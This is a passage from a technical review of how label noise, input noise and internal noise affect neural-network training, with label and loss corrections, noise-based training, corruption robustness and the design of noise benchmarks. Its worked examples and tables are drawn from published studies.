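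Input-dependent noise is also harder to notice when the only labels to check against are noisy. At a noise rate of 35%, the network matched 83% of held-back labels with the same kind of errors, although its true accuracy was 76%. With symmetric noise, it matched only 58% of the held-back labels but was 89% accurate, so someone comparing the two networks on noisy labels would have chosen the worse one.

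More data helps if the label errors are random, because they average out. With 35% symmetric noise, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 70% to 89% as the training set grew from 1% of the data to all of it. Systematic errors don't average out, because additional examples repeat them. With input-dependent noise, accuracy was 77% with a tenth of the data and 76% with all of it.

The number of classes and examples per class may also affect how much accuracy falls. In tests by Patrini and colleagues, 20% symmetric noise lowered accuracy by 1 point on MNIST, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the larger of two networks, and 10.6 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. The networks also differed, which may explain some of the difference.

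Wrongly labelled images do less harm if they look unlike the test images. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell about half as much as when the randomly labelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself. Adding images of random noise had no noticeable effect.

Larger networks often tolerate label noise better, but not always. On MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one, a network with a single layer of weights was 40% accurate and a convolutional network was 91% accurate. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) varied only a network's width. As the network widened, test error fell, rose to a peak, then fell again. This pattern, called double descent, was stronger with more label noise.

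The peak occurs around the size at which a network can just fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The smallest networks lacked the capacity to memorise. Label noise hardly affected their error on CIFAR-10 and even reduced it on MNIST. The largest networks made fewer errors than those at the peak, but more than networks of the same size trained on clean labels.

### Human mistakes

Song and colleagues cite label noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real data sets. People are more likely to mislabel an ambiguous picture than a clear one, so their mistakes should resemble input-dependent noise more than symmetric noise. Tests with symmetric noise may therefore make networks look more tolerant than they are in practice. Real data sets can also contain pictures that belong to none of the classes, but the CIFAR-100 result suggests that these do less harm.

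Researchers can study human labeling errors directly with CIFAR-10N, which pairs the CIFAR-10 images with labels from human annotators. They can find the wrong labels by comparing them with the original CIFAR-10 labels. A fair comparison with simulated noise would keep the images, network and noise rate the same and change only the source of the errors.

Training on a small, correctly labelled set can give higher accuracy than training on a much larger set with real label errors. Patrini and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with unreliable labels, and reached an accuracy of 68.9%. The same network reached 75.2% with only 50,000 correctly labelled pictures, although the training settings also differed slightly. The noisy pictures were still useful, since training on them with a corrected loss and then on the clean ones raised accuracy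 to 80.4%.

### Correcting the loss

Patrini and colleagues use the transition matrix to allow for wrong labels during training. Suppose that the network gives class i the probability pᵢ. The usual loss for an example with the label j is −log pⱼ, which penalises the network for giving that label a low probability. Their forward correction first calculates how likely the label would be after the noise:

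loss = −log (Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ pᵢ).

If a photograph of a cat is wrongly labelled "dog" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, the usual loss is −log 0.1 = 2.3. With the correction, using the class-dependent matrix above, the probability of the label "dog" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the loss is 1.05. The corrected loss therefore penalizes the network much less for its correct answer. Patrini and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training with this loss on noisy labels gives the same result as ordinary training on clean ones.

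They also describe a backward correction, which multiplies the losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T. The corrected loss, averaged over the noise, equals the clean loss, but this method usually performed worse, perhaps because inverting T can cause numerical problems.

The matrix is rarely known, so they estimate it. They train a network on the noisy labels and, for each class, find a picture that the network assigns to that class with high confidence. They assume that this picture really belongs to the class and use the network's predicted label probabilities for it as that class's row of T. Then they train again with the corrected loss. The table gives test accuracies for single training runs.

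| Training labels | CIFAR-10: usual loss | T known | T estimated | CIFAR-100: usual loss | T known | T estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.1% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 68.5% | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 58.6% |
| Class-dependent, 20% | 89.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 63.5% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| Class-dependent, 60% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

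On CIFAR-10, the class-dependent noise affected only five of the ten classes, so "60%" noise means that 30% of all labels were wrong. In those five classes, the most common label was wrong, so a network that learned to predict each class's most common label would misclassify all five and be 50% accurate, close to the 53.6% that Patrini and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-100, the noise affected every class, and accuracy fell much further.

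With the true matrix, the correction recovered almost all of the lost accuracy even at 60%, because the matrix shows that most pictures labelled "dog" are cats. But a matrix estimated from the noisy labels can swap the two classes, because if 60% of cats are labelled "dog", the picture that the network most confidently labels "dog" is probably a cat. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of CIFAR-10, so swapping them is consistent with the accuracy of 77.6%. On CIFAR-100, 60% of the pictures in each class were labelled as the next class in its group, so the same mistake could occur in every class.

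The correction also assumes that errors depend only on the class. In *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, the correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52% to 59% with 35% symmetric noise, but only from 38% to 41% with input-dependent noise. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, and each selects the examples with the smallest losses for the other to learn from, because these are the most likely to have correct labels. It reached 57% with symmetric noise and 55% with input-dependent noise.

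### Correcting the labels

LiNC, the method developed by Moturu and colleagues, tries to find the wrong labels and replace them. Every training example has a trust value a between 0 and 1, and the network trains towards a mixture of the given label and its own prediction:

target = a × given label + (1 − a) × prediction.

Training adjusts a as well as the weights. Trust rises if the loss on the given label, −log p, is smaller than the prediction's entropy, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 0.39. Trust rises if the given label is the likely class, because the loss is then 0.11, and falls if it is one of the others, because the loss is then 3.0.

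After five epochs, the program sorts the examples into three groups by trust. It uses the network's predictions as training targets for the least trusted group for another five epochs, then replaces that group's labels with the most likely classes. It leaves the middle group unchanged, because a difficult picture can have low trust even if its label is correct. On one data set with 20% noise, a wrong label had lower trust than a correct one in about 98% of comparisons.

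At stated noise rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, LiNC's mean accuracy at the last epoch was 87.1%, 84.7% and 80.2%, compared with 84.9%, 72.4% and 58.8% for ordinary training. But ordinary training had reached 88.4%, 85.6% and 81.9% at its best epoch, so stopping it then would have worked slightly better than running LiNC to the end. LiNC's main benefit is making the stopping time less important, which is valuable when there are no clean labels for choosing it.

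LiNC can also lower accuracy when few labels are wrong, because it always finds a least-trusted group. On a set of tissue images with 10% noise, its final accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary training. If annotators make the same mistake throughout a data set, the network may learn that mistake early and treat the wrong labels as correct.

Most methods of this kind need something extra, such as a known matrix, some clean data or a second network. In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by adding one term to the loss. The term gives more weight to examples whose label the network scores clearly above every other class. They report accuracy gains of up to 3.39%, and no drop in accuracy when the labels are clean.

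### What changes inside the network?

Umar and colleagues compared the internal values of networks trained on clean labels with those of networks trained on noisy labels. For each test image, they used one network's values to find the most similar image, then used the other network's values to measure how similar the two images were. In very wide networks trained with moderate label noise, the values just before the output layer were almost equivalent to those of networks trained on clean labels, but the class scores calculated from them were not. Most of the damage therefore seems to occur in the last layer.

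If so, retraining only the last layer on a small clean set might repair much of the damage. This would fit the improvement on Clothing1M after further training on clean pictures, although that experiment didn't isolate the last layer. The earlier layers can tolerate only a limited amount of noise. When Umar and colleagues trained networks on completely random labels and then fitted a new classifier to their internal values, the classifier performed worse than one fitted to an untrained network. They tested only simple networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the result may not apply to larger models.

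Each training example pushes the weights of a network's last layer in some direction. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured how many different directions these pushes effectively cover during training. The number rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell afterwards. Its peak grew from about 29 with clean labels to 97 with 60% of the labels wrong.

Wrongly labelled examples caused most of the increase. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, 95 of the 100 examples that contributed most were mislabelled. The number was 94 for CIFAR-10N, where the wrong labels are human mistakes. Difficult images with correct labels typically contributed very little, so the measure doesn't just pick out hard examples.

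In several tests, the number of directions began to rise before test accuracy fell, which suggests that it could be used to decide when to stop training. But Bathula and Joshi defined the start of the rise as a share of the eventual peak, which they knew only after training had finished. A useful stopping rule would have to detect the rise without knowing the peak.

### Wrong examples in language-model training

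A language model learns from texts instead of single labels, and a text can be partly right. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on worked solutions to competition mathematics problems. A larger model wrote solutions that ended in the right answer, and the researchers replaced a growing share of them with thoroughly flawed ones containing invented formulas and false steps.

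| Training solutions | Accuracy on 500 test problems |
|---|---|
| Right final answers, none replaced | 23% |
| 25% replaced by flawed solutions | 18% |
| 50% replaced | 14% |
| 75% replaced | 12% |
| 100% replaced | 8% |
| Written by people, all correct | 17% |

Before this training, the model solved 12% of the problems, or 17% with four worked examples in its instructions. It lost almost half of its 11-point gain over the 12% starting point when a quarter of the training solutions were flawed, and all of it when three quarters were. With 500 problems, chance can easily account for differences of one or two points, but not for the overall decline.

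Solutions that merely end in a wrong answer are much less harmful. On easier school problems, training a small model on 594 such solutions from a larger model raised its accuracy to 40%, compared with 29% for correct solutions written by people. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the larger model's wording is easier to learn from because it is closer to the small model's. When they put the human solutions for the competition problems into the larger model's words, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

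The final answer is also a poor indicator of how much of a solution is wrong. Among the solutions the researchers inspected, six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of the ten with right answers had fundamental flaws. The share of wrong final answers therefore isn't comparable to a label noise rate in image classification. Correctness mattered more in a number puzzle that requires an exact sequence of calculations, where training on right answers gave 36% accuracy and training on wrong ones gave 16%.

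### Do wrong labels do more harm than noisy inputs?

Researchers often say that wrong labels do more harm than noisy inputs. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* cites Zhu and Wu's *Class Noise vs. Attribute Noise* (2004) for this view, and Song and colleagues repeat it. But the 2004 study predates modern deep networks, and a general ranking is difficult because the two kinds of noise have no common scale. For example, it isn't clear how much grain in a photograph equals 20% wrong labels.

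Giving a clear image the wrong label can do more harm than replacing the image with random noise. An image of pure noise contains nothing useful, so the network loses one example. With a wrong label, the network loses a correct example and also learns from a misleading one. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Rolnick and colleagues supports this reasoning, since adding randomly labelled images of pure noise did no measurable harm, while adding randomly labelled real images lowered accuracy.

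This comparison doesn't settle the question for milder damage. A slightly grainy photograph with the right label is still a useful example, and may help the network handle grainy inputs later. Random label errors can also do little harm, as the almost flat curve for Fashion-MNIST shows. Wrong labels do the most damage when similar examples share the same mistake, so correcting a few systematic errors may help more than correcting a larger number of random ones.

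## Can a network be trained to tolerate noise, and at what cost?

Adding noise to the training inputs usually makes a network more tolerant of similar noise in use, but it helps less with other kinds of corruption. A suitable amount can leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, while too much can reduce it greatly. Noise that arises inside the network differs because training can strengthen the signal before that noise is added.

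### Why noisy inputs smooth the learned function

Suppose someone trains a regressor on the same examples many times, adding fresh random noise to each input every time. An input of 3 might become 2.9, then 3.2, then 3.0, always with the same label. The error stays low only if the output is nearly the same for all these values, so training favours a function that doesn't change steeply around 3.

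Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this effect mathematically. Take a network with one input x and one output y(x), let t be the label, and add noise ξ with mean 0 and variance η². The squared error for one noisy input is

½ (y(x + ξ) − t)².

If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″,

where y′ is the slope of the learned function at x and y″ is its curvature. Substituting this into the error and keeping terms up to ξ² gives

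½(y − t)² + ξ(y − t)y′ + ½ξ²[y′² + (y − t)y″].

The next step is to average over the noise. The average of ξ is 0, so the middle term disappears, and the average of ξ² is η²:

average error ≈ ½(y − t)² + ½η²y′² + ½η²(y − t)y″.

The first term is the ordinary error and the second penalises steep slopes. The third can be negative, but Bishop shows that it drops out. (The paper prints it with an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the result.) Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error gives the average label for each input. Small noise shifts this best function only by an amount proportional to η². At the solution, the average of y − t over the labels at x is therefore also proportional to η², which makes the third term proportional to η⁴ and negligible beside the second. Training with noise is then equivalent to training without noise on

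½(y − t)² + ½η²y′².

With several inputs and outputs, y′² becomes the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The penalty is half the expected squared change that weak noise causes in the outputs, so training with noise directly reduces the noise that reaches them.

The derivation assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come close to the best function. Individual labels can be far from the network's output, as long as the differences average to zero at each input. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) restates the result under a stricter condition, that the network fits the training labels almost exactly. For linear regression, the equivalence holds for noise of any size. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that adding input noise in this case is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of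 the squared weights.

Jacobsen and colleagues also point out that ordinary Gaussian noise produces unlikely examples when inputs have many dimensions. Real data often lie near a curved surface within the space of all possible inputs, and random noise in a space with many dimensions almost always points away from that surface. In their tests on surfaces in three dimensions, such as a rolled-up sheet, moving each training point along the surface instead improved predictions for new points when the surface was strongly curved. Ordinary noise may still be the better choice for tolerance to sensor noise, because a noisy sensor also pushes inputs off the surface.

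### Which noise level to train on

A flatter function is less sensitive to noise, but it can also be too flat for clean inputs. Suppose the label is always twice the input, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is y = wx. With training noise of standard deviation η, the best weight is

w = 2 / (1 + η²).

At test noise level s, the mean squared error is (2 − w)² + s²w². The table compares models trained at one of three noise levels with a model trained on an equal mixture of all three.

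| Training noise | Weight | Error, clean | Error at 0.5 | Error at 1 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| Mixture | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 2.34 | 1.18 |

At each noise level tested, the model trained at that level has the lowest error, but the model trained on a mixture of levels has the lowest mean error across them. A deep network might gain more from a mixture than this linear model does, because it can respond differently to clean and noisy inputs.

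*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* reports the same pattern for MNIST digits. The experimenters replaced a share of the pixels with random values, choosing the share separately for training and testing. At each test level, the most accurate network was one trained at a similar level. Every network was most accurate on clean digits, but those trained with heavy noise were less accurate on them than those trained with little or none.

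If the noise level during testing is unknown, the paper suggests replacing about 65% of the pixels in training, because this gave the largest area under the curve of accuracy against test noise. A much lower level would be better for a camera that usually takes clean pictures.

In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025) compared training at a single noise level with training on a mixture of levels. Their networks use the positions and velocities of simulated attackers to identify which of four tactics the swarm is using. The researchers added Gaussian noise to these measurements at 51 levels, numbered 0 to 50. Networks trained at higher levels made more errors on cleaner data and fewer on noisier data. A network trained on all 51 levels did better than the single-level networks across most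 of the range.

Besides being more varied, the mixture contained 51 times as many examples as each single-level set (244,800 compared with 4,800). The extra examples were noisy copies of the same simulated encounters, but they still gave the network many more samples of noise to learn from. A fairer test would also give the single-level networks 51 noisy copies of each encounter.

Training with an intermediate level of noise can also work well over a wide range of noise levels. *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks* (Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues, 2018) uses data from the car-parts maker Bosch to classify the condition of a fuel system into seven states. Each example has 149 inputs, either sensor readings or values calculated from them. To imitate dead sensors, Shekar and colleagues set between 20 and 140 inputs to zero and trained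 a separate network for each number. They picked different inputs for every example, because a network can learn to ignore inputs that are always dead.

The network trained with 80 dead inputs had the best average accuracy across all test levels. It was still about 85% accurate with 100 dead inputs. The network trained on complete data fell to about 50% with 140 dead inputs, little better than always guessing the most common state, which makes up 47% of the data.

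Training with dead inputs helped less when faulty sensors gave random readings instead of zeros. Training with random readings worked better for that fault, and a network trained with 80 random readings was 88% accurate when 40 inputs were random. Networks trained this way also performed well with dead inputs. If an engineer doesn't know how sensors will fail, random readings look like the better choice for training, at least on these data.

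### Does training on one corruption help with others?

Dead and random sensor readings are fairly similar faults. In early experiments on images, training on one kind of corruption gave almost no protection against others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch on distorted photographs of 16 kinds of object. Each network did better than people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

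Training on a wider variety of images didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. On the missing noise, these networks were 11% to 14% accurate. Random guessing would give about 6%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with Gaussian noise did help with other corruptions. They continued training a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding noise to half of the images, and tested it on ImageNet-C, where three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise. The table compares the results with those of AugMix, a method that blends several edited versions of each training image, for example rotated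 or with fewer colour levels. The figures for noise are calculated from the published averages over all 15 corruptions and over the 12 that are not noise.

| Training | Clean images | Three types of noise | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, five levels from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 65% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 75.9% | 59% | 47.1% |
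| AugMix | 77.5% | 40% | 50.4% |

Noise training more than doubled accuracy on noisy images. It also raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on blur, weather and digital corruptions, none of which were in the training data. That gain is small compared with the 33.8 points the ordinary network lost to those corruptions. AugMix, which uses no random noise, did better on them than noise training.

The mixture of noise levels, which matched those in the test, gave the best results on noise. A single level of 0.5 worked better for the other corruptions, although it is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. A wide mixture is therefore a good choice when only the strength of the noise is uncertain, but it isn't necessarily the best preparation for a different corruption.

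Rusak and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues mainly to the strength of the noise, which was far greater in the earlier experiments. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, replaced up to 95% of the pixels in those training images. The earlier networks also learned from scratch, while Rusak and colleagues adjusted a network that could already recognise clean photographs and kept half of the training images clean. A 2019 result by Nicolas Ford and colleagues falls between the two and fits this explanation. They trained a different network from scratch, added noise to every image, and found only a small improvement.

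The two main studies also measured different things. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network could recognise objects under a strong noise it hadn't been trained on. Rusak and colleagues averaged over mild and severe versions of corruptions that leave much of the image intact, where there is more room for a gain of a few points. The results are compatible and suggest that noise training helps modestly in general, but not against severe noise of an unfamiliar kind.

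Training on noise chosen to cause errors can make a network more tolerant of noise than training on plain Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to find the distribution of pixel noise that caused the classifier the most errors, while training the classifier to tolerate that noise. The median size of Gaussian noise needed to make the resulting classifier fail was 136.7, compared with 74.8 after training on plain Gaussian noise and 39.0 after ordinary training. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, these sizes correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35, 0.19 and 0.10. But accuracy on the 12 other corruptions was 47.7%, only 0.6 points better than after training on plain Gaussian noise.

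In *NoisyMix*, Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) edited training images as AugMix does, blended pairs of images and their labels, and added noise to the inputs and inside the network. They also penalised differences between the network's predictions for the original and edited images. They report gains of over 4% compared with AugMix on ImageNet-C, with similar accuracy on clean images and similar training compute. Some of this gain may arise because ImageNet-C includes noise types that AugMix deliberately leaves out of training. But accuracy rose by a similar amount on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, origami and other depictions of objects, so the benefit isn't limited to noise.

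### The cost in clean accuracy

Rusak and colleagues found that training with plain Gaussian noise at the best level lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.2 points. Their most robust network, which was also trained on images with altered textures, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 52.6% but lowered it on clean images from 76.1% to 74.1%. That network would be more accurate overall than the standard network only if more than about 13% of the images in use were as corrupted as those in ImageNet-C. For plain noise training, the threshold is about 2%.

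Performance on clean inputs can drop more in other tasks. Training Whisper Tiny with noise and training heartbeat classifiers with the Jacobian penalty each lowered it by about five points.

Training a network against an attacker's changes is a poor substitute for training it on random noise. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained against such changes was 29.1% accurate on ImageNet-C, ten percentage points below an ordinary ResNet-50. Much of the gap was already present on clean images, where the attack-trained network was about 60% accurate.

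The order in which a network sees corrupted and clean images also matters. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images first and then on clean ones for 160 epochs. With most types of corruption, the network remained less accurate than one trained only on clean images. At the highest standard severity, Gaussian noise and pixelation lowered final accuracy by more than two percentage points, most blurs lowered it by less than two, and changes in brightness did not lower it.

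Much of this loss came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In Pawlak's experiments, the rate shrank by 3% per epoch, so after 140 epochs of corrupted images it had fallen to about a seventieth of its starting value. The clean images that followed therefore had little influence on the weights. Resetting the learning rate when the clean images began removed most of the loss. Mixing clean and noisy images throughout training, as Rusak and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

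### Learning from inputs that are almost all noise

A network can learn something useful even when noise hides nearly everything in each training image. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, released in June 2026, tested simple networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. Each pixel in the training images had a probability p of being replaced by a random brightness. The labels stayed correct, and the test images were clean. Each test was repeated with 100 different draws of noise.

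When random values replace 75% of the pixels, a person can hardly recognise the training images. Networks trained on them were about 80% to 90% accurate on clean MNIST digits and 70% to 80% accurate on the other two sets. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was around 70% or higher on all three sets. Even with more than 90% replaced, it was well above the 10% expected from guessing, and it collapsed only as the share approached 100%.

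Averaging explains how this is possible. Suppose a certain pixel has an average brightness of 0.8 in pictures of one class and 0.2 in another. After 90% of the pixels are replaced with random values that average 0.5, the averages are 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53 and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. This difference of 0.06 is almost impossible to detect from a single image. But with about 5,400 images per class, the random error in each average is only about 0.004, so the difference is easy to detect.

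The paper proves that very wide networks trained on nearly pure noise rely on these averages. Let xₖ be the brightness of pixel k in a test image, mᵢₖ the average of that pixel over the clean training images of class i, and mₖ its average over all classes. Apart from random fluctuations, the network chooses the class with the highest value of

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ (mᵢₖ − mₖ),

where d is the number of pixels. In other words, it assigns the image to the class whose average picture it most resembles. The rule doesn't depend on the number of layers or the exact distribution of the noise. When almost every pixel is random, the training images are statistically interchangeable, and the first useful information to emerge from the noise is the difference between class averages.

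The analysis also predicts how clearly the right class stands out. The power SNR of the network's output should be proportional to

(1 − p)² × d × (training images per class).

Raising the share of random pixels from 94% to 97% halves the surviving signal, so keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) would take four times as many images. In tests on MNIST with 97% random pixels, the SNR grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of pixels times the number of images, as predicted.

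The evidence that real networks follow this rule is strongest above 90% noise. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks with 2,048 units per layer on 4,000 images and fitted the formula to their outputs with a few constants. At 97% noise, the formula matched the average outputs almost perfectly on all three sets. It also reproduced the fall in accuracy from 90% to 100% noise, but fitted less well below 90%. The paper also reports that the simpler networks had about the same accuracy as a class-average classifier at around 90% noise. That is weaker evidence, because the class-average classifier's accuracy is fixed and the networks' falling accuracy had to equal it at some noise level.

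The result depends on how different the class averages are, because these networks don't recover the hidden details of the images. Digits are centred and similar in size, which gives each class a recognisable average. Photographs of cats in many positions would average to a featureless blur, as would photographs of dogs, so the same method would probably fail on them.

### Noise inside the network

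Analog chips add noise to a network's internal values. This noise enters only after the network has processed the signal, and training can take advantage of that. Borras and colleagues added Gaussian noise after every layer and compared the midpoint noise level, at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance, for networks trained with and without noise. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10; LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network.

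| Network | Midpoint, trained without noise | Midpoint, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, batch normalisation | 0.33 | 2.11 |
| Fully connected, no batch normalisation | 1.63 | 2.89 |
| LeNet-5, batch normalisation | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| LeNet-5, no batch normalisation | 0.25 | 1.62 |

Part of the improvement comes from larger weights. If the noise after a layer has a fixed size, doubling that layer's weights doubles the signal and raises the SNR by 6 dB. Borras and colleagues checked this in LeNet-5 by adding noise at one layer at a time, and they compared networks with unrestricted weights to networks with weights restricted to between −1 and 1. With batch normalisation, the average weight in the layer before the noise grew to between 13 and 51 times as large in the unrestricted networks as in the restricted ones. The restricted networks were less tolerant of noise.

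Batch normalisation makes this growth possible because it scales the values back down before the next layer. In networks without it, the weights hardly grew, and restricting them made almost no difference. Training with noise still raised the midpoint in those networks, so larger weights can't be the whole explanation.

This method doesn't work for noise in the inputs. When a noisy photograph enters the network, larger weights amplify the signal and the noise equally, so the noise-to-signal ratio of the output stays the same.

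Larger weights don't help against multiplicative noise either, because that noise grows with the signal. In networks with batch normalisation, training instead splits the values at the noisy layer into two groups, one near zero and one very large. Values near zero stay near zero when multiplied by random noise, and large values almost always stay far from it, so the next layers can tell the two groups apart even though the exact values are lost. When Borras and colleagues replaced all the values in each group with a single number, accuracy hardly changed, which supports this explanation.

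With this two-level code, some layers tolerated multiplicative noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ while losing no more than 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The code worked only when the noise affected a single layer, and it did not work in the last few layers. When every layer was noisy, the midpoint was below 1 in all tests.

A chip can also reduce internal noise, without retraining the network, by repeating a calculation and averaging the results. Averaging N runs divides the noise by √N but takes N times as much computation. Borras and colleagues found that repeating the most sensitive layers more often than the others improves accuracy for the same total number of runs. In one network for MNIST digits, accuracy rose from 68.2% with every layer run twice to 87.1% with the runs distributed by sensitivity.

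### Updating normalisation statistics during use

Batch normalisation also allows a trained network to be adapted to corrupted inputs without labels or further training. It subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, the program calculates both from the current batch of examples. In ordinary use, it relies on fixed values stored from the training data, which may not fit corrupted inputs.

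For example, suppose one unit's values had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and fog changes these to 3 and 1. A scene that gave a value of 7 in clear weather now gives 4. The network normalised the clear value to (7 − 5)/2 = 1, but with the stored training statistics it normalises the foggy value to (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5. If the program instead calculates the mean and standard deviation from a batch of foggy pictures, the result is (4 − 3)/1 = 1, and the later layers receive the same value as in clear weather.

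In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Steffen Schneider and colleagues recomputed ResNet-50's batch normalization statistics on corrupted images, leaving its weights unchanged. This lowered its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. The correction can undo shifts in the size and spread of the network's internal values, but it can't restore detail that blur or noise has destroyed.

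The new statistics have to come from enough inputs with the same corruption. If half the batch is foggy and half is clear, the mean fits neither half. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues combined the new statistics with the stored ones when they had few images. With this precaution, 32 images were enough for a clear benefit.

The contents of the batch matter too. If a camera records only snowy roads for an hour, the method removes the extra brightness whether it comes from the snow or from a fault. The method also requires batch normalisation. Most vision transformers normalise each input separately, so they have no stored statistics to update.

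## How should a noise test be designed so that its result can be trusted?

In many of the comparisons so far, the results differed by only a few percentage points, and the design of a test alone can produce a difference that large. The noise levels, the mix of corruptions, the training data, the number of test items and the quality of the test labels matter just as much as the choice of score.

### Noise levels

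An experimenter who sees the results before choosing the noise levels can, even unintentionally, pick the levels at which a favoured method looks best. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, chose their noise levels by comparing images before they tested any model. They tested three classifiers that score each image on a list of named concepts, then choose a class from those scores.

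Zhang and colleagues used ten corruptions. Four, including Gaussian noise and fog, came from ImageNet-C, which already defines their severity levels. The other six imitate faults such as dead pixels, lost rows and dust, and had no established scale, so the team measured how much each fault changed 500 images, using PSNR and structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas, and equals 1 for identical pictures. They aimed for every fault to worsen steadily, from a PSNR of about 25 dB at severity 1 to a PSNR of 12–14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30–0.40 at severity 5.

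A single setting can't always meet both the PSNR and SSIM targets. A patch covering 30% of the picture lowered PSNR to 11.8 dB, but SSIM was still 0.67 because the rest of the picture was intact.

Images that are equally similar to the originals can also differ greatly in how hard they are to classify. The table shows results for one of the classifiers, which is 70% accurate on clean ImageNet pictures.

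| Corruption | Severity | PSNR | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch over part of the picture | 1 | 24.6 dB | 0.97 | 65% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 24.5 dB | 0.58 | 54% |
| JPEG compression | 5 | 24.7 dB | 0.71 | 24% |
| Dead pixels in a regular grid | 3 | 18.3 dB | 0.49 | 55% |
| Dead pixels at random | 3 | 17.8 dB | 0.49 | 35% |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 18.4 dB | 0.34 | 30% |

The two kinds of dead pixels each remove 6% to 7% of the pixels and give almost the same PSNR and SSIM, but accuracy differs by 20 points between them.

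Zhang and colleagues warn that different corruptions at the same severity aren't necessarily equally difficult, and that at severity 5 their own faults are often harsher than those from ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, this type of classifier did worse under the six sensor faults, with an average accuracy of 48%, than under the other four corruptions, with 63%. On ImageNet, it did better under the sensor faults, with 33% compared with 18%. The difficulty of a corruption therefore also depends on the images.

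Another option is to set the levels so that a reference model does equally badly on every corruption, but this equalises the difficulty only for that model. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, fog was the mildest corruption for one of the three classifiers in this study and the regular grid of dead pixels was the mildest for the other two, even though all three use CLIP to process images.

Severity steps are therefore suitable for comparing models on one corruption, but not for comparing one corruption with another. The levels should cover the severities that will occur in use, but stop before every model's accuracy falls to chance, because the models then can't be told apart.

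### The mix of corruptions

An average over corruptions gives extra weight to any kind of damage that appears in several versions. ImageNet-C has four types of blur but only one change of brightness. If a training method lowers the corruption error by 15 points on every blur, mCE falls by 4 points, whereas the same improvement on brightness lowers mCE by 1 point.

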